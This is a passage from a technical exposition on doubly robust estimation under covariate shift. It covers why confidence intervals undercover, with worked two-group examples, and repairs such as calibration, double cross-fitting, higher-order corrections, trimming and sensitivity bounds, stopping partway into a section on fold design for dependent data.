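Cross-fitting does not remove the product of the two fitted functions' errors, so an interval can miss its stated coverage even when the analyst evaluates every model on fresh data. Double robustness guarantees that the estimate converges to the true value if either function is right, but it does not guarantee that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

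### The estimate converges while coverage falls

Suppose the model in the two-group example keeps predicting 0.7 for group B as the sample grows, because its penalty does not shrink. The estimated weights are 0.75 and 2.0 at n = 1,000 and converge to the true values, 0.625 and 2.5, but their error shrinks only like n^(−1/4). The target sample is always ten times as large as the source sample.

| Source sample, n | Weight for group B | Estimate is centred on | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | Coverage |
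|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.760 | 0.0155 | 0.6 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2.22 | 0.756 | 0.0053 | 1.1 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 2.34 | 0.753 | 0.0017 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.41 | 0.752 | 0.0006 | 3.1 | 12% |

The estimate converges to 0.75, but the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks. The bias is the average product of the two errors. With the model's error fixed at 0.1, the bias shrinks only as fast as the weight error, like n^(−1/4), while the standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2). So when one function's error stays fixed, the other function's error affects the estimate at first order.

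Coverage can also fall when both functions converge but one does so too slowly for the product condition.

If the weights come from a correctly specified logistic regression, adjusting the standard error for their estimation can make the interval valid. This adjustment does not help when the weights come from a penalised classifier, whose estimates are biased.

### Recalibrating both functions

*Doubly robust inference via calibration* (van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone, 2024) repairs the interval by recalibrating each fitted function after cross-fitting and before computing the corrected estimate. The recalibration is an isotonic regression on the function's own fitted values. It gives a non-decreasing step function, and the new prediction on each flat piece is the average outcome of the cases there.

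They developed the method mainly for treatment effects, but their theory covers other linear targets, including averages over a shifted population. For a shifted mean, the steps are these:

1. Divide both samples into K folds. For each k, fit the regression f̂_k and the weight v̂_k without fold k of either sample.
2. Give every source and target unit its prediction and weight from the functions fitted without it.
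3. Regress the source outcomes on these predictions by isotonic regression, using all n source units at once. Call the fitted step function g.
4. Find the non-decreasing function h that minimises (1/n) Σ h(v̂(X_j))² − (2/N) Σ h(v̂(Z_i)), which is the least-squares criterion for weights.
5. Compute the corrected estimate with g(f̂) as the regression and h(v̂) as the weight.

On each step of h, the calibrated weight is the fraction of target units that fall on that step divided by the fraction of source units that do. An analyst who used a classifier can get the same weights by calibrating its scores with isotonic regression and converting them to odds. Unlike ordinary cross-fitting, this procedure also requires folds in the target sample, because step 4 evaluates the weights on target units.

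Steps 3 and 4 fit and evaluate functions on the full sample, which cross-fitting normally avoids. This does little harm because non-decreasing functions of a single number form a small enough class for full-sample fitting to work. The flexible learners are still cross-fitted.

In the two-group example, the source units with prediction 0.7 have an outcome rate of 0.6, so g moves their prediction to 0.6. The weights of 0.75 and 2.0 become 0.625 and 2.5. Penalties that pull predictions together without changing their order cause errors that isotonic regression can undo.

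Calibration cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the model predicts 0 for group A and 1 for group B when the true order is the reverse, the best non-decreasing fit is 0.84 for everyone. The calibrated weights still bring the estimate to 0.75. If the weights also rank the groups in the wrong order, calibration sets them all to 1, and the estimate is the source average of 0.84.

### Which part of the bias calibration removes

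Among source units with the same calibrated prediction, the residuals sum to exactly zero. The weight error is the sum of its average at each prediction level and a remainder. The average is constant wherever the prediction is constant, so its product with the residuals also sums to zero. Each residual is the regression error plus outcome noise, so the average's contribution to the product term equals a weighted sum of outcome noise. Calibration therefore turns this part of the product term from a systematic bias into sampling noise with mean zero.

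Calibrated weights do the same for errors in the regression. On each step of h, the weighted share of source units equals the share of target units, so an error in f that depends only on the weight level cancels between the plug-in part and the correction.

Errors that vary within a step remain after calibration. Suppose group B has two equal halves, with outcome rates of 0.5 and 0.7 and true weights of 3.5 and 1.5. If neither learner separates the halves, everyone in group B gets a prediction of 0.6 and a weight of 2.5. Both functions are perfectly calibrated, but the estimate converges to 0.75 while the target average is now 0.73.

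The theorem therefore requires the error of either the regression or the weight to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The other function may converge arbitrarily slowly or to a wrong limit. Calibration adds an error of order n^(−1/3) to each function, which is small enough not to matter.

The theorem also requires partial orthogonality. Suppose the regression is the accurate function. Let e(f) be the average weight error among cases with the same prediction, e(f, μ) the average among cases with the same prediction and the same true rate, and m(f) the average true rate among cases with the same prediction. The bias that calibration leaves is, up to sign,

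E_P[(e(f, μ) − e(f)) (μ − m(f))].

The factor μ − m(f) is no larger on average than the regression error. If the average weight error changes smoothly with the prediction and the true rate, the other factor is also at most a multiple of the regression error. The leftover bias is then on the order of the regression error squared, which is where the n^(−1/4) comes from. This smoothness condition fails if the small errors left in the regression line up almost perfectly with the errors in the weights. The usual product bound still applies then, so the worst-case guarantee is no weaker than without calibration.

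### An interval that allows for the wrong function

After calibration, the usual variance formula remains valid if both functions converge to the truth, even if one does so slowly. If one function is wrong, calibration replaces the bias with sampling noise that is correlated with the noise already in the estimate. This can raise or lower the variance, and the usual formula does not account for the change.

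Van der Laan and colleagues account for it with a bootstrap. They keep the cross-fitted functions fixed, draw observations with replacement, repeat the isotonic regressions and the estimate, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. The analyst does not need to know which function is wrong. The bootstrap also takes little computation, because it does not retrain a forest or a neural network. Their version resamples a single data set, so for a shifted mean the analyst would resample the source and target units separately.

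This was tested on 5,000 simulated data sets per setting, with samples of 250 to 10,000 people and one function deliberately misspecified. The calibrated estimate had less bias and better coverage than the standard one. Intervals that didn't allow for the misspecified function covered the true value too often or too rarely, depending on which function was wrong.

Another weakness when one function stays wrong is that the large-sample guarantee holds for each fixed population but not uniformly across similar ones. For a population slightly different from the one under study, the interval may need a much larger sample to reach its stated coverage. The distortion grows with the wrong function's error, so fitting both functions well still matters with calibration.

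### Benchmark results

The harder test used data sets with real covariates and simulated outcomes, so the true treatment effect was known. Van der Laan and colleagues fitted both functions with boosted trees and compared the standard cross-fitted estimate with the calibrated one. The data sets include the 2017 and 2018 rounds of a causal inference competition (ACIC), an infant health programme (IHDP), and job-training records that combine a small treated group with a large general survey (Lalonde). The table gives bias and root mean squared error (RMSE) relative to the average size of the effect.

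| Data set | Coverage, standard | Coverage, calibrated | Bias, standard | Bias, calibrated | RMSE, standard | RMSE, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIC 2017, setting 18 | 21% | 71% | 0.371 | 0.169 | 1.01 | 0.607 |
| ACIC 2017, setting 20 | 29% | 89% | 1.82 | 0.534 | 2.16 | 1.48 |
| ACIC 2017, setting 22 | 40% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.147 | 0.109 |
| ACIC 2017, setting 24 | 30% | 90% | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.370 | 0.269 |
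| ACIC 2018, 10,000 people | 63% | 73% | 1.47 | 1.50 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| IHDP | 58% | 55% | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.461 | 0.470 |
| Lalonde, CPS survey | 14% | 65% | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.193 | 0.330 |
| Lalonde, PSID survey | 48% | 83% | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.190 | 0.432 |
| Twins | 96% | 96% | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.112 | 0.110 |

Calibration raised coverage in seven of the nine cases, often by a lot, but coverage reached 95% only on the twins data. In the 2017 settings, calibration cut bias by roughly half to three-quarters. In both Lalonde comparisons, bias fell but RMSE rose by 70% or more because the estimates became noisier.

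In the CPS comparison, the calibrated estimate's bias is about a fifth of its spread, which should lower coverage by less than one percentage point. The rest of the shortfall in coverage must come from standard errors that were too small or estimates that were far from normally distributed. Only 167 of the 16,177 people in that data set were treated, so a few people carry most of the weight. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of calibration, because the researchers truncated the treatment probabilities for the standard estimate only.

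Another of their simulations came closer to the situation the theory describes. The outcome followed an additive formula that boosted trees could learn. Treatment followed a rough function of up to 16 covariates, and they estimated this function with random forests. As the number of covariates grew, the standard interval's coverage got much worse, while the calibrated interval's coverage stayed closer to 95%.

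### Two rough functions from separate folds

Double cross-fitting changes how the analyst fits the functions, whereas calibration adjusts them after fitting. Newey and Robins proposed it in 2018, and *Double Cross-fit Doubly Robust Estimators* (McClean, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to more kinds of learner.

Each fitted function has a systematic error, which is the same on average over all possible training samples, and a random error, which changes from one training sample to the next. Averaged over training samples, the product of the two functions' errors at a point x is

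(systematic error of v̂) × (systematic error of f̂) + Cov(v̂(x), f̂(x)).

If the analyst fits the two functions on separate folds, the fitted functions are independent, so the covariance is zero and only the systematic errors are left. Undersmoothing, which means smoothing each function less than is best for prediction, then helps. It lowers the systematic error and raises the random error, but the random error largely averages out over the held-out observations.

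For example, suppose the regression has a systematic error of 0.02 and a random error of 0.1, and the weight has a systematic error of 0.05 and a random error of 0.5. The usual limit on the bias is the product of the total errors, 0.102 × 0.502 = 0.051. With separate folds, the limit is the product of the systematic errors, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

To estimate a shifted mean, one would fit the regression on one part of the source sample, fit the weights on a second part together with the target covariates, and compute the correction on a third. Rotating the three parts through these roles recovers the precision of the full sample.

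McClean and colleagues prove that the interval is valid if the average smoothness of the two functions exceeds d/4, where smoothness is roughly the number of derivatives and d is the number of covariates. Suppose each prediction uses a neighbourhood with only a few observations. The neighbourhood's width is about n^(−1/d), and a local polynomial fit has a systematic error of about n^(−β/d) for a function with β derivatives. The product of two such errors is n^(−(β₁+β₂)/d), which is smaller than n^(−1/2) when β₁ + β₂ exceeds d/2, or equivalently when the average smoothness exceeds d/4. The analyst does not need to know the smoothness in advance. Nearest-neighbour averages with about log n neighbours also work, but only if the condition holds when at most one derivative of each function is counted, which requires fewer than four covariates.

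They analysed a different target, the average covariance between two variables at given covariates, which arises in causal inference. They simulated it with a true value of 10, one covariate, and functions of smoothness 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, where a value below 1 allows a jagged curve. Ordinary cross-fitting needs a smoothness above 0.5 here, and double cross-fitting needs one above 0.25. Coverage followed these thresholds. Both kinds of interval reached about 95% at 0.6, but only the double cross-fitted one did at 0.35. Each setting had 100 simulated data sets, so the observed coverage of a correct interval could easily be four points off.

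At 0.1, neither method worked. An even rougher fit kept its coverage, but it used the exact covariate distribution and the true smoothness. With folds of 5,000 observations, its intervals averaged about 250 wide, while the quantity being estimated was 10. The researchers estimated that bringing the width below 10 would take roughly 850,000 observations.

The theory is also hard to apply with many covariates. With ten covariates and 10,000 observations, a neighbourhood that contains about one observation spans about 40% of each covariate's range. The local polynomial in the theorem would have 8,008 terms.

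Tuning is another difficulty. In one simulation, the best estimate of the target used fewer neighbours than the best predictions did, so cross-validation on prediction error would choose functions that are too smooth for estimating the target.

### Estimating the product term

A higher-order correction leaves the functions alone and subtracts an estimate of the product bias. Choose a list of k features b(x), such as powers and interactions of the covariates. Two quantities show how far the fitted functions are from the truth along these features:

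a = (1/n) Σ v(X_j) b(X_j) − (1/N) Σ b(Z_i),

c = (1/n) Σ b(X_j)(Y_j − f(X_j)).

The vector a is the imbalance that remains between the weighted source and the target, and c is the pattern that remains in the residuals. With S for the source average of b(x)b(x)ᵀ, the second-order estimate is

θ̂₂ = θ̂ − aᵀS⁻¹c.

The calculation leaves out products of a source observation with itself, which would add a bias of their own.

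In the two-group example, let the features be indicators for groups A and B, the weights be 0.75 and 2.0, and the predictions be 0.9 and 0.7. The imbalance is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.1 for group A and 0.2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = −0.1 for group B. The residual pattern is 0 for group A and 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 for group B. The correction is (−0.1) × (−0.02)/0.2 = 0.01, which equals the bias, so subtracting it moves the estimate from 0.76 to 0.75.

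With real covariates, the features capture only part of each error, and the product of the uncaptured parts remains. Adding features reduces the uncaptured parts, but k features add variance of order k/n². Ignoring constants, 1,000 features at n = 10,000 raise the variance by a tenth and the standard error by about 5%. If both functions are smooth, the covariate distribution is smooth enough, and k is close to n, the condition is again that the functions' average smoothness exceeds d/4.

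The second-order correction can also make the estimate worse. If the model overpredicts by 0.1 in both groups, the two biases cancel and the corrected estimate already equals the true value, 0.75. A second-order correction with an indicator for group B alone would subtract 0.01, giving 0.74.

*On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2026) compares the squared errors of the two estimates in large samples. For some targets, such as the average variance of an outcome at given covariates, the bias always has the same sign, so the second-order estimate is never noticeably worse and sometimes much better. There is no such guarantee for the mean outcome under a treatment or for a shifted mean, because errors can cancel. The paper proves results about squared error and reports no coverage figures. The same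 researchers' tests of the product condition are based on the size of the second-order correction.

The table compares the smoothness conditions. The last column supposes ten covariates and an outcome regression with two derivatives.

| Method | Condition on smoothness β₁ and β₂ | Further assumptions | Derivatives the weight needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-fitting | √(β₁β₂) > d/2 | None on how the errors align | More than 12.5 |
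| Calibration | The larger of β₁ and β₂ exceeds d/2 | Partial orthogonality | More than 5 |
| Double cross-fitting with local polynomials | (β₁ + β₂)/2 > d/4 | Undersmoothed fits on separate folds | More than 3 |
| Higher-order correction | (β₁ + β₂)/2 > d/4 | Suitable features and a smooth covariate distribution | More than 3 |

### Why nobody can beat the product without assumptions

These methods seem to contradict *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023). In that paper, the analyst receives two fitted functions from a black box and assumes only that each lies within some unknown distance of its true function. In the worst case, the typical error of any estimator is then at least a constant times the product of the two distances, or 1/√n if that is larger. The ordinary corrected estimate already achieves this rate.

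They prove the bound for three quantities, including the average covariance that McClean and colleagues study. Liu and colleagues report that Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis extended the bound to the average treatment effect and the effect on the treated. Estimating the effect on the treated is itself a covariate-shift problem, with the untreated as the source population and the treated as the target population.

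The proofs construct two situations that look the same in the data but have different answers. They divide the covariate space into a huge number of tiny cells with equal shares of the target population. In the first situation every cell is the same, while in the second a coin flip assigns each cell one of two types.

| | Situation 1, all cells | Situation 2, half the cells | Situation 2, other half |
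|---|---|---|---|
| Source density relative to target | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| True outcome rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Share of source units | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The source outcome rate is 0.6 in both situations, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6. The target average is 0.6 in situation 1 and (0.7 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575 in situation 2. An analyst who predicts 0.6 for everyone and gives everyone a weight of 1 is exactly right in situation 1. In situation 2 the regression error is 0.122, the weight error is 0.204, and the bias is their product, 0.025.

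An estimator could tell which situation holds only if two observations fell in the same cell. A sample of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, so with five billion cells there is about a 1% chance that at least one pair shares a cell. For this reason, the proof for a binary treatment in *It's Hard to Be Normal* uses a number of cells that grows at least as fast as n². No estimator can tell the two situations apart, so none can be accurate in both.

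### Why the repairs do not contradict the bound

Each repair requires an assumption that rules out situation 2. Double cross-fitting and higher-order corrections require smooth functions, and a smooth outcome rate cannot jump between 0.7 and 0.45 from one tiny cell to the next. Partial orthogonality rules out the perfect alignment between the two errors that makes the bias as large as the product allows. Van der Laan and colleagues state that some such assumption is unavoidable. They also cite a proof by Bonvini and colleagues that, for the average covariance, no method can improve on the rate of the calibrated estimate under similar assumptions.

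The bound also concerns only the worst case, so an estimator can match the best possible worst-case rate and still do worse than another estimator in every other case. Liu and colleagues show that a second-order correction with few features relative to n keeps the worst-case rate. The correction also reduces the bias whenever the features capture the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee this reduction without assuming more about the functions.

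Whether the extra assumptions are plausible depends on where the errors come from. Outcome rates that flip between billions of cells are hard to imagine for age or income, but it is easier to imagine both fitted functions having errors in the same places on a larger scale. An analyst who fits both with the same kind of forest, covariates and depth limits may smooth away the same rare subgroup in both, as with the two halves of group B, where calibration left a bias of 0.02. Fitting the two functions with different learners, or adding features for subgroups the analyst suspects are unusual, addresses this more directly than correcting the estimate further.

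## Thin overlap, a changed outcome relationship and dependent data

An interval can miss its stated coverage even when both fitted functions are exactly right, if very few source cases resemble a large part of the target, if the relationship between covariates and outcome differs between the populations, or if the observations are not independent. Cross-fitting does not solve any of these problems.

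### Effective sample size

A few heavily weighted observations can dominate a weighted average. The effective sample size measures how far this has gone:

effective sample size = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations whose average would have the same variance as the weighted average, if every observation were equally noisy. In the two-group example, 800 people have weight 0.625 and 200 have weight 2.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640.

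Now suppose the source is 99% group A and 1% group B, while the target is still half and half. Group A's weight is 0.505 and group B's is 50. A sample of 1,000 has about ten people from group B, who carry half of the total weight. The squared weights sum to about 25,250, so the effective sample size is about 40.

An analyst can compute this number before seeing any outcomes. When the model uses the true outcome rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.078, and an estimate of 0.75 has an interval from 0.60 to 0.90. A wide interval is appropriate when the data contain little information about the question, but the reported interval is often too narrow.

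### Skewed estimates and understated standard errors

For example, suppose the source is still 99/1 but group B's true outcome rate is 0.95, which makes the target average 0.925. The model predicts both rates exactly. The sample has ten people from group B, and the chance that all ten have outcome 1 is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

In those samples, each of the ten has a residual of 0.05 and a weight of 50. If group A's outcomes match its rate, the correction is 10 × 2.5/1,000 = 0.025 and the estimate is 0.95. The variance formula gives a standard error of 0.0092, about a quarter of the true 0.035, because the sample contains no 0s from group B, which are the outcomes that make the estimate vary. The interval runs from 0.932 to 0.968 and misses 0.925. Resampling the data would not help, because it cannot add the missing 0s.

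If exactly one of the ten has outcome 0, the estimate falls to 0.90 and the reported standard error rises to 0.048. The estimates are therefore skewed, with many slightly too high and a few far too low, and the ones that are too high have the narrowest intervals. With the group sizes held at 990 and 10, coverage is about 44%. The model and the weights are both perfect, so neither a violation of the product condition nor a problem with cross-fitting explains the low coverage.

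The understatement can be just as large in simulations with many covariates. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) studies targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), a method related to the corrected estimate. TMLE adjusts the model's predictions until the weighted residuals average zero and then averages the adjusted predictions, whereas the corrected estimate adds the weighted residuals to the plug-in. With 1,000 people, severely thin overlap and a poor outcome model, one version had a variance of 0.846 across simulated data sets, but the usual formula gave 0.056, so the standard error was too small by a factor of 3.9. Even if the estimate were unbiased and normally distributed, the interval's coverage would be only about 39%. A bootstrap estimate of the variance was closer, at 0.475, but still too low.

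One version multiplies each person's adjustment by the inverse of their treatment probability, so someone with a small probability can receive a very large adjustment. Another version instead uses the inverse probabilities as weights when fitting the adjustment. The second version's variance was 0.112, against 0.091 from the formula. Both versions have the same limiting distribution when overlap is good, but the choice between them matters much more under thin overlap than large-sample theory suggests.

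### Targeting fold by fold

Cross-fitting can make TMLE more fragile if the analyst fits the adjustment separately in each fold. Liu, Kudela and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated medical study in *Doubly Robust Estimation and Inference for Longitudinal Win Probabilities with Ordinal Outcomes*. They estimated the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient has a better outcome than a randomly chosen untreated one, with ties counted as half, averaged over six visits. They generated 1,000 data sets of 5,000 patients, used five folds, and fitted both nuisance functions with the correct formulas. To thin the overlap, they doubled the coefficients of the treatment model, which pushes treatment probabilities toward 0 and 1.

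| Estimator, all with five-fold cross-fitting | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| TMLE, adjustment fitted in each fold | 50.7% |
| TMLE, one adjustment fitted on all folds together | 90.4% |
| Corrected estimate (plug-in plus weighted residuals) | 95.5% |

The fold-by-fold version had a bias of −0.0113, and the pooled version had a bias of −0.0029. Because both formulas were correct, the likely cause is the adjustment step, which in each fold relies on the few heavily weighted patients among 1,000. Pooling the folds gives this step five times as many. The corrected estimate has no adjustment to fit. Under a milder change, with the treatment model's coefficients multiplied by 1.5, coverage was 90.4% for the fold-by-fold version and 95.7% for the pooled version.

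When overlap was good, the ranking reversed, and TMLE often had the smaller root mean squared error. The experiment also used simple parametric models, so it does not show how the corrected estimate behaves when a flexible learner estimates very small probabilities.

Heavy weights do not always reduce coverage. In the survival-time simulations of *Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis* (2026), the standard estimate had heavier tails as the follow-up period grew, but its intervals did not systematically undercover. A small effective sample size is a reason to check the interval, for example by simulating from the fitted models, but does not prove it wrong.

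### Overlap that vanishes as the data grow

Most theory for the corrected estimate keeps the two populations fixed while the samples grow. This is a poor description of a study in which unlabelled records accumulate by the million while experts label a few thousand. Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap*, let the probability of having a label, π(x), shrink toward zero as the data grow. Their effective sample size is

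(n + N) / E[1/π(X)],

where n + N counts labelled and unlabelled units together and the average is over all of them. If a population of 10,000 is half group A and half group B, and the analyst labels 16% of A and 4% of B, the average of 1/π is 0.5 × 6.25 + 0.5 × 25 = 15.625. The result is 640, the same as from the weights.

They prove that the cross-fitted estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the effective sample size, which can be much slower than 1/√n. Suppose group B's share of the source is 1% at n = 10,000 and falls in proportion to 1/√n, so it is 0.1% at n = 1,000,000. The effective sample size grows from about 400 to about 4,000, so a hundredfold increase in data shrinks the standard error by a factor of 3.2 rather than 10. If the share instead falls in proportion to 1/n, a case the theorem excludes, the source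 always has about the same number of people from group B and the effective sample size never grows.

Two other conditions depend on the effective sample size. The product of the two fitted functions' errors has to shrink faster than one over the square root of that size. The Lindeberg condition also has to hold, meaning that no small set of observations dominates the variance. Testa and colleagues note that this condition is harder to satisfy when labels are rarer, because the weights on the rarest cases keep growing. The skewed example illustrates a violation in a finite sample, because the ten people from group B dominate the variance.

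In one of their simulations, with 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled observations and ten covariates, the corrected estimate had close to 95% coverage for a pair of outcome means. Coverage was slightly lower for the plug-in, far lower for weighting alone, and near zero for the labelled average. Each result comes from 100 data sets. Overlap was poor, but the learners had an easy task because the fitted linear and logistic models had the same form as the true ones.

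*How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) identifies when ordinary inference stops working for fixed populations. Treatment probabilities can come arbitrarily close to zero if they do so rarely enough that their inverses have a finite average. The standard error then still shrinks like 1/√n, and ordinary inference needs only a version of the product condition that uses the largest errors instead of the average errors. If the average of the inverses is infinite, a clipped estimate can still be approximately normal, but it converges more slowly and both fitted functions must be more accurate.

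### What trimming does to the quantity being estimated

A common response to thin overlap is trimming, which removes the kinds of case that are too rare in the source. The table compares trimming with clipping for the 99/1 source, using the model that predicts 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B. The true rates are 0.9 and 0.6.

| What the analyst does | Estimate converges to | Standard error, n = 1,000 | True value of the quantity |
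|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the full weights | 0.75 | 0.079 | 0.75 |
| Caps the weights at 20 | 0.78 | 0.032 | 0.75 |
| Removes group B from the source only | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| Removes group B from both samples | 0.90 | 0.0095 | 0.90 |

It is easy to remove group B from only the source sample by mistake when writing the code. The plug-in part then still includes predictions for group B, but no residuals remain to correct them. Removing group B from both samples gives a valid and precise interval for a different quantity, the average outcome in group A. An analyst can honestly report it as that, but it does not answer a question about the whole target population. It also helps to describe the remaining population in familiar terms, such as "adults under 80", because readers can't do much with "people whose estimated weight is below 20".

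A gentler alternative reduces the weight on poorly overlapping cases without dropping them, which also changes the target. In *Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis*, an estimator that shifted weight away from patients with poor follow-up had a variance between 41% and 92% of the standard estimator's when overlap was thin in both treatment and follow-up. Capping the standard estimator's weights kept the original target but introduced bias. Over the longer horizon, capping cut the variance to 13% and 52% of its uncapped value in two settings, with bias of up to 0.078. Over the shorter horizon, the same cap rule raised the variance by more than a third. An analyst who caps the weights therefore can't assume that the added bias comes with lower variance.

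*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) keeps the original target and bounds the worst-case bias from trimming. The bound requires an explicit assumption about how far outcomes in the region without overlap can differ from what the rest of the data predict. If the source had no one from group B, the data would support only the rate for group A, and the analyst would have to assume a range for group B's rate. Assuming only that it is between 0 and 1 would put the target average anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. Assuming that it is within 0.15 of the model's 0.7 would narrow this to between 0.725 and 0.875.

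### When the outcome relationship changes

Thin overlap at least leaves traces in the weights. A change in the outcome relationship leaves none. Let μ_Q(x) be the average outcome at covariates x in the target. The true target average is E_Q[μ_Q(Z)]. With accurate fitted functions, the corrected estimate converges to E_Q[μ(Z)], because every outcome it uses comes from the source. The remaining bias is

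E_Q[μ(Z) − μ_Q(Z)],

which is the target average of the change in μ, with its sign reversed. The formula does not contain f, v, n or K. Better learners, more folds and more data leave it as it was.

Suppose group B's outcome rate is lower in the target than in the source, where it is 0.6. The table uses the true source rates and weights from the original 80/20 example.

| Group B's rate in the target | True target average | Bias | Coverage, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000 | Coverage, n = 10,000 and N = 100,000 |
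|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.750 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.58 | 0.740 | 0.010 | 91% | 59% |
| 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.025 | 72% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 21% | 0% |

All four rows produce the same kind of data, with source outcomes at rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and target covariates split evenly, so no calculation on those data can distinguish the rows. In every row, the held-out residuals average zero in each group and the weights balance the covariates perfectly.

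Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates*, ran a version of this experiment for a related problem, in which the target sample lacks a covariate rather than the outcome. Their method assumes that the missing covariate has the same distribution in both populations, given the variables recorded in both samples. They violated this assumption while keeping the model for the weights correct. As the violation grew, bias increased and coverage fell for all three methods they compared, including the doubly robust one.

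They also applied the method to UK Biobank, a large British health database. They split 7,919 people at age 65 and hid a genetic score from the older group. A test showed no sign that the score's distribution, given the recorded variables, differed between the age groups. They could run this test only because they still had the scores they had hidden.

The direct remedy is to collect some outcomes in the target. If the rate in group B had fallen to 0.5, the source model's predictions would be 0.05 too high on average in the target. Detecting an error of that size with 80% probability would take about 530 labelled target cases, even if the source model were known exactly. Those cases alone would give an estimate of the target average with a standard error of 0.02, about the same as the corrected estimate's. A small labelled sample can therefore reveal a large change but not rule out a small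 one.

### How much of a real shift covariates explain

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined how often the assumption holds, using 680 studies across 65 sites from two projects in which many research teams ran the same experiment at different sites. It used data from one site to estimate a result at another, then checked the estimate against the outcomes there. Intervals that adjusted for differences in participants' recorded covariates still contained the result too rarely. Although the sites followed a common protocol, the differences between them that covariates did not explain were large enough to matter.

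Those projects are in social science, where recorded covariates are mostly demographic. Detailed clinical records may explain more of the difference between two groups of patients. But the studies don't support assuming covariate shift by default, and an analyst who relies on it needs a reason specific to the application.

### Bounds and sensitivity intervals

A sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that the outcome relationship doesn't change with a limit on how much it changes. In one version, the analyst chooses a number Λ and assumes that, at given covariates, the probability of each outcome in the target is between 1/Λ and Λ times its probability in the source. For a yes-or-no outcome with source rate p at those covariates, the target rate is then at least the larger of p/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − p), and at most the smaller of Λp and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ. Averaging these lowest and highest rates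 over the target's covariates gives bounds on the overall target rate.

| Limit Λ | Group A's target rate | Group B's target rate | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| 1.25 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.83 |

The analyst then widens the bounds at both ends to allow for sampling error. If group B's true target rate is 0.5, the target average of 0.70 lies within the bounds for Λ = 1.25 but outside those for Λ = 1.1.

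*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) tests such bounds in simulations where the outcome distribution changes. As the source sample grew, the ordinary bootstrap interval's coverage fell because the interval narrowed around the wrong value. The bounds kept their coverage, and their width stabilized. With a limit of 1.5, their coverage was close to nominal in all four simulated designs. With a limit of 2, it was 100%, a sign that the bounds were wider than necessary.

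Data without target outcomes cannot determine Λ, so it is better to report how large a change would overturn the conclusion. The original interval, from 0.714 to 0.786, supports the claim that the target average is above 0.70. The lower end would drop to 0.70 if the target rates were 0.014 lower on average, which would happen if the rate in group B alone were 0.028 lower. Someone who knows the two populations can judge whether such a fall is plausible more easily than they can judge what value Λ should take.

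Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler found that, on a standardised scale, the shift that covariates did not explain was often no stronger than the shift in the covariates themselves. An analyst can measure the covariate shift and use it to choose a plausible limit on the unexplained shift, which might narrow the bounds.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, build on a model that would produce this pattern. It divides all possible cases into many small regions and multiplies the probability of each region by an independent random factor. Covariates and outcomes are then disturbed with the same strength. The variance of a source average, as an estimate of the target average, becomes approximately

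(1/n + δ²) × Var,

where Var is the variance of a single observation and δ measures the strength of the shift. If δ² is 0.001, the shift doubles the variance at n = 1,000 and accounts for 99% of it at n = 100,000. The standard error never falls below δ standard deviations, so the interval stops narrowing.

The analyst estimates δ from how much more the two samples' covariate averages differ than sampling error would explain. In sales records for 50 items from ten stores, the differences between stores followed a roughly normal curve that was wider than sampling error alone would produce, as the model predicts. But estimating δ requires many averages, and the two-group example has only one covariate. The model also treats the change as random. If the target hospital has introduced a new treatment, outcomes shift in one direction for a reason the covariates do not reflect, and the estimate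 of δ can be far too small.

### Folds for clustered, networked and time-ordered data

The argument for cross-fitting requires held-out observations to be independent of the training data. Patients in the same hospital, sales in the same shop and measurements on successive days are usually not independent of one another.

As an extreme example of information leaking between folds, suppose every record in the two-group source sample appears twice and the learner reproduces its training outcomes. With five random folds, a held-out record has its copy in the training data 80% of the time. When it does, the model returns the copied outcome and the residual is zero. The correction therefore shrinks from −0.05 to −0.01, and the estimate is 0.79. The reported interval runs from 0.774 to 0.806 and misses 0.75 despite cross-fitting.

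The usual repair is to design the folds around the dependence, so that no training observation is related to a held-out one.

| Structure of the data | Fold design | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
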